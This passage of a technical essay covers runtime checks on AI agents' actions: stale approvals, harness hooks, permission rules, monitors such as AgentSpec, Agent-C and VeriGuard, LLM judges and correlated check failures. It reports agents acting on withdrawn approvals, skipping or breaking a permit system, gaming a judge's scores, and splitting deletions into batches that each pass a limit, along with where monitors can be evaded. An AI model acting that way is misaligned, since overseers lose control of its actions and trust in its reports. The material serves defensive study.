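If Bob's agent runs the matching transaction at the same time, PostgreSQL cancels one of the two with an error. The harness reruns the cancelled transaction, which finds only one doctor on call and changes nothing. Under PostgreSQL's default setting, both updates could succeed, even though each update statement includes the count. The strict setting protects the rule only if every program that changes the rota uses it.

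The other remedy is for both programs to lock the same row first, such as a row that represents tonight's shift. Zheng and colleagues tested this with an agent that deleted files while another program added references to them. A check for references within the deletion statement itself worked if the reference was already there. But when the other program was still adding it, all 100 deletions left a reference to a deleted file. When both programs locked the file's row before checking, no deletions left such a reference, and the typical deletion took only 0.2 milliseconds longer.

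An agent that only reads can also cause problems. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes a test in which one agent wrote a ticket twice, and a second agent read the first version and handed the work on. Snapshot isolation didn't catch the outdated read, because it checks for conflicts only when a transaction writes.

### Saved plans and fencing tokens

Some actions take too long to fit in one transaction. A saved Terraform plan, for example, may wait hours for a review. Terraform will not apply the plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made. But if a colleague has altered a server by hand, the state file is still the same, so Terraform may apply a plan that no longer matches the server.

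Locks don't fully solve the problem for long jobs. A lock normally expires so that a crashed worker can't hold it forever. Suppose worker A takes a 30-second lock and then freezes for a minute. The lock expires, worker B takes it and writes new data, and then A resumes and overwrites B's work.

A *fencing token* stops a process whose lock has expired from overwriting the next holder's work. The lock service gives each new holder a higher number, and the storage system refuses any write whose number is lower than the highest it has seen. If process A has number 33 and process B has already written with 34, the storage system refuses A's late write.

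AWS's plans already had an order, so their numbers could have served as fencing tokens. If AWS had stored the number of the latest plan for each DNS name and rejected updates from lower-numbered plans, the delayed worker's update would have failed. AWS's DNS service can make an update depend on an existing record, a feature the workers' locks used, so a record containing the plan number could probably have enforced this check. After the outage, AWS switched off the automation worldwide and promised to fix the race condition before turning it back on.

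Fencing works only if the system that receives the write stores the number and compares it with the numbers on later writes, which most email services don't do. The number shows only which worker is more recent, so a newer worker's write would still be accepted even if its plan were full of mistakes.

### Facts an agent read earlier

An agent may act on something it read hours ago, so all the work it has done since falls between the check and the use. There is little research on this gap so far. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by main subject and found only two about it.

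*Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) proposes a monitor that records where each fact came from, when the agent read it and whether anything has since cast doubt on it. An agent that checked someone's calendar early in a conversation would have to check it again before booking a meeting much later. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a harness designed to recheck, when it sends an action, every fact that could have changed, even if an earlier preview was fine.

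It makes sense to have a program, rather than the model, keep the check true until the action runs. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 scenarios about outdated memories, found that a model can recognise that a memory is out of date and still fail to use the new information.

Approvals can go out of date too. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave agents tasks in which the owner withdrew an approval, or changed a fact behind it, partway through. The prompt told the agents to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Each cell shows how many runs the agent completed without authority.

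| Model | No notice of the change | Notice of the change | A tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

(Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface refused some of the tasks.) In many of the runs without notice, the agent had no way to discover the change. But even when checking the data again would have revealed it, the models often didn't check. The status tool helped GPT most because GPT nearly always used it.

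Santos-Grueiro found that two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, by default run an approved call without rereading the approval or the facts behind it. A version check on the data wouldn't catch a change to the approval alone.

For a ten-minute approval, the harness should save the exact command and the facts the person saw, then recheck those facts as part of the write. If the person approved deleting 1,187 accounts and the condition now matches 1,950, the harness should request approval again.

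Keeping a check true is harder when the approval and the data are in different systems, because one transaction can't cover both. In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval system issues a short-lived, single-use permit for that exact action. The data system uses up the permit in the same step as the write. If a manager withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the action can still run until the permit expires.

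## Writing the checks and placing them where they cannot be skipped

A permit protects a system only if the agent can't act without one. *Opt-In Isn't a Guardrail* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes a permit system for the agents that write Zabriskie, a chat app for concert audiences. Every proposed change had to come with a file stating its scope, its risk and the evidence that it worked. In about three weeks, agents skipped or broke the permit nine times. After each failure, Meiklejohn added another safeguard, usually written by an agent, and one of these safeguards locked everybody out. Some were firmer instructions, which made no difference to the next agent, and others were scripts that an agent could choose whether to install.

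Even after the agents started filing correct permits, the app went down during a concert. The tests behind one permit had confirmed that a page appeared while it was loading, but the page crashed once it had loaded, and every screen in the app went blank. The permit system would have delayed the repair by about ten minutes, so Meiklejohn bypassed it and rolled back three deployments through the hosting service.

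A check therefore has to test the right fact at a step the agent cannot skip, and people need a way to bypass it in an emergency.

### Four places for a check

| Place | Who can skip it | What it can see | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | The agent, by ignoring or forgetting it | Only what the agent has read | A few words in every prompt |
| A probe that the agent chooses to run | The agent, by not running it | The live system, but only when the agent looks | One tool call each time |
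| A hook in the harness | Anything that reaches the system by another route | Every call the harness handles, the task and the session so far | Milliseconds per call, plus an engineer's time |
| A rule in the target system | Only someone with permission to remove it | The data at the moment of the change, but not the reason for it | Little to run, but it binds everyone who uses the system |

Even strong models sometimes fail to follow instructions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer who had paid by credit card and wanted the refund sent to PayPal. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to send the money to PayPal even though its prompt said that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. It is still worth putting a rule in the prompt, because the agent will then waste fewer calls on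 actions that the harness refuses.

A probe that the agent can choose not to run has the same weakness. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 often acted on outdated approvals even though it had a tool for checking them.

A hook in the harness runs whether or not the agent remembers it, but it must be able to stop the call. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) tested this while attackers tried to mislead an agent. When the harness only told the agent which rule it had broken and asked for a new plan, 11.9% of attacks succeeded. When the harness also blocked the offending tool call, no attacks succeeded, and the agent completed slightly more of its proper tasks (63.3%, up from 62.1%).

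*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a hook that works with 14 agent frameworks. It pauses each tool call, searches the arguments for 22 suspicious patterns, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers put together, and stopped six of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 6%.

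All six false alarms were database queries with an `OR` in their conditions, which resembles a common attack. The online shop's deletion of inactive accounts also has an `OR`, so Aegis might stop it too. But it wouldn't stop the deletion for matching 480,000 accounts, because a hook that reads only the text of a call can't count the matches.

Aegis also doesn't cover calls that bypass the software it is attached to. A rule in the target system does. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can take away the agent's permission to delete accounts directly and give it a guarded function instead:

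```sql
REVOKE DELETE, TRUNCATE ON accounts FROM agent;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION delete_inactive_accounts() TO agent;
```

Here `agent` is the database user that the agent logs in as, and the function performs the deletion and the row count in one step. The administrator creates the function with the option `SECURITY DEFINER`, so it runs with the administrator's permissions. The agent's user must not own the table, because an owner can grant itself the permission again. The function should also set its own limit, such as 5% of the table. If the agent supplied the expected number, it could count 480,000 matching accounts and pass in that number, and the check would allow the deletion.

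Cloud services have similar rules. Amazon's database service offers deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion of a database until somebody turns it off. This would probably have stopped Terraform's `destroy` command from deleting Grigorev's production database. The agent's credentials shouldn't include permission to change the setting, because the agent could then turn it off before deleting the database.

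The drawback of putting checks in the target system is that it has little information about the task. A database can reject an order that has no customer, but it has no record that a manager asked for about 1,200 deletions. A good division is to put rules that should hold for everyone in the target system and rules that depend on the task in the harness.

### What a monitor can enforce

In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of any monitor that only watches a program's steps and stops the program before it takes a forbidden one. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at a definite point, after which nothing can repair it. Let *G* be the set of runs that the rule allows, σ a run outside it, σ[..*i*] the first *i* steps of σ, and τ any continuation. The condition is

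$$\sigma \notin G \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau \notin G$$

Computer scientists call such rules *safety properties*. "Never send a message after reading a file" is one, because once the agent sends such a message, nothing it does later can undo the violation.

A monitor can't enforce the rule "Every customer who pays receives the service." However long a customer has waited, the service may still arrive, so the monitor can never detect a violation. It can stop the seller from doing anything else after taking the money, but it can't make the seller deliver.

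Similarly, a harness can block a refund until the shop has logged the return, but it can't guarantee that everyone who returns an item gets a refund. A five-day deadline would make it clear when a refund is overdue, but the harness still couldn't prevent late refunds, because it can't stop time from passing. A nightly job that lists overdue refunds would be more useful.

Schneider also assumes that the monitor sees every relevant step and that the program can't tamper with the monitor. Both are hard to ensure when an agent has a shell. The agent can delete a file with `rm`, a line of Python or some other program, so a hook on the delete tool alone would miss most ways to delete it. If the harness keeps its rules in a folder the agent can edit, the agent may change them while fixing something else.

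Schneider's analysis implies that several monitors running at once enforce all of their rules, so a team can write many small checks instead of one large one.

### A trigger, a condition and a response

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, designed a small language for writing such rules. This one concerns an agent that can transfer money:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
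enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the harness evaluate the rule, here a proposed transfer. The condition describes the dangerous case. The `!` means "not", so the condition is true when the recipient isn't a family member. The response is what the harness does if the condition is true. Here it asks the user, but it could also stop the agent, run a fixed action, or ask the model to reconsider.

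Suppose the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob. The transfer goes ahead if the recipient is the user's son Bob, but the user has to confirm the transfer if the agent has picked a new employee with the same name. The rule works only if `is_to_family_member` identifies the recipient correctly, so the function should compare account numbers rather than names.

AgentSpec attaches to the LangChain toolkit at three points: before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. Checking a condition takes less than three milliseconds on average, while an average coding task takes about 25 seconds.

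The largest test gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, with one handwritten rule per kind. The agent ran code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The paper reports "over 90%", which fits if we exclude two kinds of risk where the agent's code didn't contain the requested fault. The researchers examined the flagged programs, judged 58 harmless and let them run, so about one alarm in six was false. All the requests were risky, so the test can't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

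In a second test, a simulated household robot without rules carried out 79% of the tasks likely to break something and 29% of those likely to start a fire. With rules, it carried out no hazardous tasks in any of ten categories, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a third test, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios. These results mainly show that the language can express useful rules, since people wrote the rules with these same kinds of danger in mind.

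### Rules about the order of actions

Some rules depend on what happened earlier in a session, such as "authenticate the customer before opening or changing the account". Kamath and colleagues built Agent-C to enforce rules of this kind. For a shop, one of them amounts to

$$\forall t:\ \text{call}_t = \text{open}(o)\ \Rightarrow\ \exists t' < t:\ \text{call}_{t'} = \text{identify}\ \wedge\ \text{result}_{t'} = \text{owner}(o)$$

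Before the agent opens an order, an earlier call must have identified the customer, and that customer must own the order. Without the ownership requirement, a customer could log in as themselves and then ask for someone else's order.

Before each tool call runs, Agent-C adds it to the record of the session. It then uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true, to check whether the session could still end within the rules. If not, the model has to produce a different call. When Agent-C has full access to the model, it can go back to the word where the call went wrong and continue from there. With commercial models, it has to reject the whole call and ask again.

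The language can also require one call to follow another, as in "after changing the address, send a notice". Schneider's limit applies to such rules. Agent-C can stop the agent from finishing normally until it has sent the notice, but if the agent never manages to send it, the session ends in an error with the address already changed.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. With Agent-C, every model followed the rules in every task. The last two columns count tasks that the agent completed without breaking a rule.

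| Model | Tasks | Rules followed without Agent-C | Completed without Agent-C | Completed with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | Retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

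In another 17 retail and 17 airline tasks, the customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied in five of the retail tasks and two of the airline tasks, while no model complied in any task with Agent-C in place.

The perfect scores follow from the design, because Agent-C refuses any call that breaks the rules and the researchers scored the agents on the same policies. The scores would be perfect even if somebody had forgotten to write a rule. The agents also completed more tasks, which is more informative because a gate that only refused calls might have reduced the number. The weakest model gained the most. Both commercial models are now over a year old, and newer ones may break fewer rules unaided.

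Agent-C assumes that nothing else changes the data while it checks, so it needs the protections against outdated checks described earlier. It also records a customer's consent through the `action_confirmed` tool, which the agent can call to satisfy the ordering rule without asking the customer. The harness should instead take consent directly from the customer's reply or a button press.

It is also slower than a simple hook. With Qwen3-32B, ordinary tasks took an average of 480 seconds with it, 333 without it and 409 with AgentSpec. In this comparison, AgentSpec had rules for the same policies and kept the agent within those policies in 84% of retail tasks, a figure reported by the developers of a competing system.

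### Where the checks come from

The best-understood checks are the ones people write, and a few of them can cover many dangers. In the AgentSpec tests, 12 rules covered 250 dangerous household tasks, and one rule about what the robot may pour liquid onto prevented 96 of them. But people mostly write rules for dangers they have thought of, so researchers have tried to derive checks from other material.

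The oldest approach derives checks from recorded behaviour. Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, runs a program many times and records the values of its variables. It starts with a long list of possible relations, such as "*x* is never negative" or "*a* always equals *b*", and keeps the ones that no run has violated.

These rules are guesses, because a relation can hold in every recorded run by coincidence. Suppose none of a shop's last 200 clean-up jobs deleted more than 1,500 rows. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1.5% of sound jobs might still exceed that limit. False alarms also add up across rules. If a system learns 1,000 rules and each wrongly stops one sound action in 1,000, independently of the others, then 63% of sound actions will set off at least one alarm.

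Lou and colleagues saw this problem when they compared T2C, their tool for turning tests into checkers, with other methods on 20 silent failures. One of these methods learned relations between variables from recorded test runs, much as Daikon does. It produced 116,852 checks, caught three of the failures and raised many false alarms. One of its checks was that a certain sampling rate is always 0.1, which was true only in the test environment. Another was that the size of a cache never equals an unrelated time limit.

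TrainCheck (2025) applies the idea to training AI models, where a fault can spoil a model without causing an error. It caught 18 of 20 reproduced faults within one training step. Training repeats the same few operations many times, which may make its regularities easier to learn than those of a database with thousands of functions.

Past incidents are a second source of checks. Oathkeeper, the tool from *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, uses the tests that developers add after fixing a failure to learn which events should follow which. For example, a program that locks a file should later unlock it. In the T2C comparison, Oathkeeper learned 3,264 rules from 37 past failures, and these rules caught five of the 20 new failures. The variable relations caught three others, so the two methods complement each other.

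Checkers built from existing tests did better, catching 15 failures. A developer who writes a test has already stated what should happen, so T2C doesn't have to guess it from data. One test for HDFS, a system that stores files across many machines, takes a snapshot of a folder, adds data to a file in that folder, and checks that the file's length in the snapshot stays the same. T2C turned this test into a checker that runs whenever live users take the same steps in the same order, and it caught a real failure in which snapshots were changing.

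T2C produced 672 checkers from four systems. The checkers that caught failures came from tests that were, on average, 3.9 years older than those failures. The developers had known what to check but had tried it only on a few examples. T2C missed five failures, either because no test covered the broken guarantee or because the related test was unusable. When the researchers wrote a suitable test for one of the five, the resulting checker caught the failure.

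The same approach would work for an agent's harness. If a shop has a test checking that one sample refund doesn't exceed the order's price, an engineer can turn that test into a check on every refund the agent proposes. The tests for deletion and payment code are a good place to start.

Language models can write checks too. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model three sample rules, a description of the agent and, for the coding agent and the robot, a tenth of the dangerous cases. The model's rules stopped 87% of the risky code in the remaining cases and prevented five of the eight driving offences. For the robot, the paper's abstract reports 95.56% precision and 70.96% recall, but the results table lists 95.56% as the share of dangerous cases that the rules stopped, which is normally called recall. The rules missed about 4% of the dangerous cases if the table is right, or about 29% if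 the abstract is.

When o1 was asked to write a rule to prevent harmful spills, it banned all pouring, so the robot couldn't water a plant. Its rule against deleting critical settings covered only the files named in its examples. A person reviewing the rules could have spotted both mistakes.

Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 translate the shop's written policy into Agent-C rules. On the ordinary retail tasks, a small Qwen model got the same results with these rules as with handwritten ones: no violations and 42.1% of tasks completed. Claude's job was easier than o1's because the policy already specified what was forbidden. The trial also used only honest customers, who would be less likely to find a gap in the rules.

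VeriGuard tries to make model-written checks more reliable by proving them correct. A model turns a request such as "never email anyone outside the company" into a Python function and a set of formal conditions, and asks the user about anything ambiguous. VeriGuard then tests the function and uses a program verifier to try to prove that it meets the conditions. The verifier works with the kind of statement that Hoare introduced in 1969. The function then checks each of the agent's actions before the action runs.

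Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on a benchmark with ten scenarios, ten agents and 400 attack tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks from 51.9% to zero. The first draft of the generated function stopped most attacks, and clarifying and testing it appears to have stopped the rest, which left little for the proof to improve on this measure.

The proof also shows only that the function matches the conditions, and a model wrote both. Suppose a condition requires the address to contain `shop.com`. The verifier would approve a function that allows mail to `ana@shop.com.example.net`, which is outside the company. The researchers acknowledge that a person has to check the conditions against what the user meant. A model also extracts the facts for the function from the agent's text at run time, and the proof doesn't cover errors in that step.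 Before a deletion, taking the identifiers straight from the proposed call would be safer.

### Fixed checks and model judges

Instead of writing rules, a team could ask a second model to judge whether each action is acceptable. StateMirror, which looks facts up, did better than three such judges on faulty commands, and two of the studies above had similar results. DynaGuard, a small model trained as a judge, raised the share of retail tasks in which Qwen3-32B followed the rules from 38% to 77%, but lowered the share it completed from 26% to 10%. On the attack benchmark, a judge with the same information as VeriGuard also stopped every attack, but the agent completed 40% of its tasks with the judge and 63% with VeriGuard. All these comparisons come from the teams that built the rule-based systems, so the judges may not have been set up as well as they could have been.

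Wahi (2026), in *LLM-AS-A-JUDGE IS NOT AN ORACLE*, makes a stronger objection to judges, based on several months of running systems that improve their own prompts. In each system, one model rewrites a prompt, a judge scores the results, and the system keeps the version that scores best. In one case, the judge gave higher scores to explanations that used certain technical terms, so the rewriting model changed the prompt to require those terms in every explanation. The score for reasoning rose from 23% to 80%, but the system was no better at finding faults in contracts.

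An agent that can retry after a refusal may keep rewording its reason for deleting a table until the judge accepts it, even without intending to deceive. Rewording doesn't change the number of rows in the table, so a fixed check on the row count returns the same result each time.

Rewriting the judge's instructions didn't help much either. Over four rounds of changes, the share of projects on which a code-quality judge exactly matched the reference scores fell from 46% to 43%. Agreement rose to 52% when Wahi made the judge give its reasons before its score, which is an easy change to make.

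Wahi's solution is to give fixed checks the last word. Let *M* be 1 if a proposed change passes all the fixed checks and 0 otherwise, and let *T* be the judge's verdict in the same form. The system applies the change only if

$$M \wedge T = 1$$

The judge can therefore reject a change that the fixed checks accept, but it can't overrule their rejections. In about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals by the fixed checks. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because six were reversals after scores had dropped. Another seems to be an early prototype incident in which the system accepted a broken prompt and a person caught it later. Wahi also doesn't report how many of the 13 the judge would have approved.

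The main objection to Wahi is that only a model can judge meaning at scale, and Wahi largely agrees. No fixed test can tell whether a new rule captures a general principle or just memorises an example. In one contract, a judge treated a stray semicolon as more serious than an illegal three-year term, and Wahi says this kind of error still has no mechanical fix. No simple lookup would have stopped the PocketOS deletion either.

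A fixed check can also make the same mistake every time. One of Wahi's checks required an agent's quotation to share at least half its words with a reference passage, and it failed correct answers that left out standard wording. The early prototype's accident also involved a fault in ordinary code. The rewriting model had replaced the grading criteria with a placeholder, so the grader stopped giving scores. The program that read the grader's output silently filled in a 3 for everything, which happened to be closer to the human average than the real scores had been.

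Wahi's ordering makes sense for exact checks, such as whether an identifier names a site. If the lookup finds 883 sites in a list of apps, the harness should block the deletion whatever a model argues. A sound job may exceed a guessed limit on the number of rows, so the harness should still hold the action but let a person raise the limit. The judge is most useful for actions that pass every fixed check, where it may notice that the agent is about to delete a volume to fix a password.

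## What the checks miss and how to measure it

Even a check that the agent can't skip will let some harmful actions through. Most misses have one of four causes: the check is broken, the action is valid but does the wrong thing, the harm comes later, or many small actions each pass but do harm together.

### A broken check

On 4 October 2021 Facebook was doing routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that links its data centres. According to Facebook's account, published the next day, somebody issued a command meant to assess available capacity, and it disconnected every data centre instead. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through.

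Another automatic check then made the outage worse. Facebook's smaller sites run the DNS servers that the rest of the internet uses to find the company. If one of these servers can't reach a data centre, it stops advertising its address, because this usually means that its connection is faulty. With the backbone gone, they all stopped at once, so nobody could reach them even though they still worked. The loss of DNS also broke many of the tools engineers would have used to investigate, so Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down.

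Facebook had long run drills that took a data centre or a whole region offline, which helped it restart safely, but it had never simulated losing the backbone. Facebook didn't say whether anyone had tested the audit tool with a command it should block. Without such tests, a broken check is hard to notice because its log is empty, as it would be if the check worked but had nothing to block.

A check that works as designed can still approve a wrong action if the agent gives it false information. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a model that checks an airline agent's actions against the airline's policy. The model approved one payment because the agent claimed a gift card with a $200 balance covered a $192 fare difference. It approved another change because the agent claimed a certain flight existed on the requested date. Both claims were false, and only the simulated booking system's rules stopped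 the two actions. The model should have looked up the balance and the flight instead of relying on the agent's claims.

### A valid action that means the wrong thing

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent that looks after a database finds that a backup disk is 95% full. The agent thinks the folder `/backups/active/` holds backups still in progress, so it deletes everything in it. The folder actually holds the restore points that production relies on. The command is valid and matches the approved patterns, and the agent has permission to run it. If the database's own disk then fails, the data is permanently lost.

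A lookup could catch this if it tested whether a backup with a successful restore test would still exist after the deletion. But a lookup can easily test something slightly different. He and Yu's sample request for a backup clean-up includes a condition named `active-restores-exist`, which requires at least one storage volume labelled as a backup. Emptying a folder leaves its volume in place, so this condition would still be true after the agent had deleted every restore point. Most reviewers would probably miss the problem because they would read only the condition's name.

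He and Yu also tested a set of fixed policy rules on synthetic changes to databases, clusters and access permissions. The rules approved 34.7% of the unsafe changes. They checked only the structured request, which didn't contain the evidence that a change was dangerous.

### Harm that comes later

The repair tasks in the InfraBench benchmark show how much a test run right after an action can miss. Gao and colleagues, who created the benchmark, sorted many of its checks into three groups and added up the results for all 18 combinations of model and agent software.

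| What the checks tested | Passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The system works again | 1,276 of 1,395 | 91.5% |
| The repair lasts, for example after a restart | 131 of 162 | 80.9% |
| The agent has cleaned up | 189 of 486 | 38.9% |

The groups come from different mixes of tasks, so they aren't successive stages of the same repairs. The clean-up figure is especially narrow because it comes from only two of the 12 tasks. One was based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server no longer matched its entry in a shared registry. Agents often restored the service but left the marker that declared the incident open, which is untidy but not disastrous. Only one of 54 checks for this clean-up step passed.

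The durability failures matter more for a tripwire. An agent can correct a network setting on a running machine without saving it, so the fault returns at the next restart, perhaps months later. In a storage task, a hidden limit on recovery speed could remain after the agent had corrected the visible settings. Fifteen of the 18 combinations missed such hidden settings at least once.

The best combination, Claude Code with Fable 5, completed only 28 of 36 attempts perfectly (77.8%), though it averaged 89.2% with partial credit. The lowest average was 45.5%.

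Checks run just before the action can't detect these effects. The harness can restart a copy of the changed system and repeat the tests there, then run them again on the live system a day and a week later. The backup or old version has to stay available until the last test passes.

### Small actions that add up

Suppose the online shop gives its agent a deletion function that returns an error if asked to remove more than 5% of the accounts at once. The agent's faulty condition still matches 480,000 of the 600,000 accounts, so the call fails. The agent reads the error message and splits the job into batches, each just under 5% of the accounts that remain. After 32 batches all 480,000 accounts are gone, and every batch has passed the check. This can happen without the agent meaning to evade the check, since splitting a large job is ordinary good practice.

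The limit has to apply to a running total. If the function let agents delete at most 5% of the accounts that existed at the start of the month, it would block the second batch. The total should be stored in the database, where every agent's deletions count towards it and no agent can reset it.

Separate programs can also take actions that are each sensible but harmful together. Facebook's DNS servers each responded sensibly to a faulty connection by no longer advertising their addresses, and together they made the company unreachable. A rule that always kept a few servers advertising would have needed information about the other sites, which is hard to get when the network is down.

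### Why extra checks help less than expected

If three checks each miss 20% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. But suppose that one harmful action in ten is invisible to all three, as the backup deletion was to tests of syntax, permission and approved patterns. That tenth gets through however many such checks there are. Let *m* be the miss rate of each check, *u* the share of harmful actions that none of them can detect, and *k* the number of checks. If the checks are independent on the remaining actions, their joint miss rate is

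$$u + (1-u)\left(\frac{m-u}{1-u}\right)^k$$

| Number of checks | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if 10% are invisible to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% |

In the last column, the third check removes one percentage point and the fourth removes almost nothing. A check that detected half of the invisible actions would remove far more, even if it were worse at everything else.

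The best-known test of independence used whole programs. Some engineers had hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a vote among the programs' outputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, then all ran on the same million random inputs.

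Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas independent failures would have produced about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. The students had made some of the same mistakes without talking to each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases.

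Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students disputed the result for years. They called the experiment's programming process casual and argued that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. They also said that their own experiments had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that programs can fail on the same input for different reasons, so counting identical faults doesn't show whether failures are independent. They added that the critics had never tested whether failures coincided. A NASA-led group tested this on 20 programs written with a method close to the critics' own and also found that failures weren't independent.

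Knight and Leveson clearly had the better evidence on independence, but they never concluded that voting was useless. In their own data, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% for one program to 0.004% for a vote of three.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. Two or more of the 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected, and the shared mistakes appeared across different models and programming languages. Taking the majority vote of three programs cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the 387. Two sound programs will always outvote it, so a team that had already discarded its worst program would gain less from voting.

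### Dependence between checks on agents

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agents' actions fail to catch an action that a gate should block. The fixed checks, 174 patterns that a program searched for in the text of each action, missed 13.4% of the 560 such actions when used alone. Each of the model judges in the table missed 10.5%.

| Pair of checks | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
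|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns and a model judge | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Judges from different developers shared nearly as many misses as judges from the same developer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, so better judges may still miss the same things. The agent's own model is a particularly poor judge. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), which used questions about medical images, all six models tested were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves.

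Pairing fixed patterns with a judge looks much better, though seven shared misses are too few to prove that the two fail independently. The patterns missed about 6% in two collections of cases from the project that built them, but 52.9% in a third collection about cloud services and identity management, which they weren't written to cover. A check that works differently from the others adds little if it is bad at catching the kind of action in question.

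When Yang added a set of patterns for cloud services, the miss rate of the patterns alone fell by a fifth. But a panel of three judges would also have caught everything the new patterns caught. A team considering another check should therefore count only the harmful actions that the new check catches and the existing ones miss.

He and Yu had more success with a panel of models from different families. The models had different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer, and could read different parts of the system's state. The panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single model reviewing its own proposal and 21.0% for a panel of copies of one small model. When all its members had the same generic role, the mixed panel approved 14.8%.

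The results may differ because Yang's judges all read the same text and nothing else, so they all lacked the same facts. Giving each checker different information may matter more than using different models, but neither study tested this directly. The 0.3% rate also comes from about two approvals in 600 trials (120 synthetic scenarios, each run five times).

### Planting faults to measure the miss rate

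Waiting for real misses takes too long. In the earlier cost example, one action in 200 was wrong and the check caught 80% of those, so a reviewer would expect to find about one miss in 1,000 approved actions. It is quicker to plant faults, by deliberately proposing harmful actions on a copy of the system, and count how many the check lets through.

1. Decide what counts as a miss. One of Yang's judges missed 1.4% of harmful actions if asking a person counted as a catch, and 9.8% if it didn't. The second figure is the right one for an agent that works at night with nobody on call.
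2. Take a sound action and change one thing that matters, as *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) recommends. For the shop's deletion, that could be the server's address, the login condition or the date of the last restore test. The unchanged action must still pass, because a check that blocks everything also catches every fault.
3. Run the faulty action without the check and confirm that it does harm. In *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which planted faults in agents' prompts, 13% of the attempts had no effect. If a harmless action passes, that isn't a miss.
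4. Write down the reason the check should give for refusing, a practice from *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). If a check refuses a deletion on the wrong server only because the test copy has no backup record, it hasn't caught the fault.
5. Replay past incidents, including other companies'. Atlassian's list of site identifiers and CrowdStrike's file with 21 fields are both easy to imitate.
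6. Break the check's inputs. Make the lookup time out, return nothing, or return last month's answer. The result should be a refusal or "unknown", and never a pass.
7. Switch the check off and repeat the tests. If they all still succeed, they weren't testing the check. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) did this with five protections in turn, and each removal made between two and 15 of the 43 tests fail.

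The core of the test is a short loop:

```python
missed = []
for fault in planted_faults:
    result = gate(fault.action, fresh_copy(fault.state))
    if not (result.stopped and result.reason == fault.expected_reason):
        missed.append(fault.name)
print(len(missed), "missed of", len(planted_faults))
```

Each fault gets a fresh copy of the system so that damage from one miss can't affect the next test.

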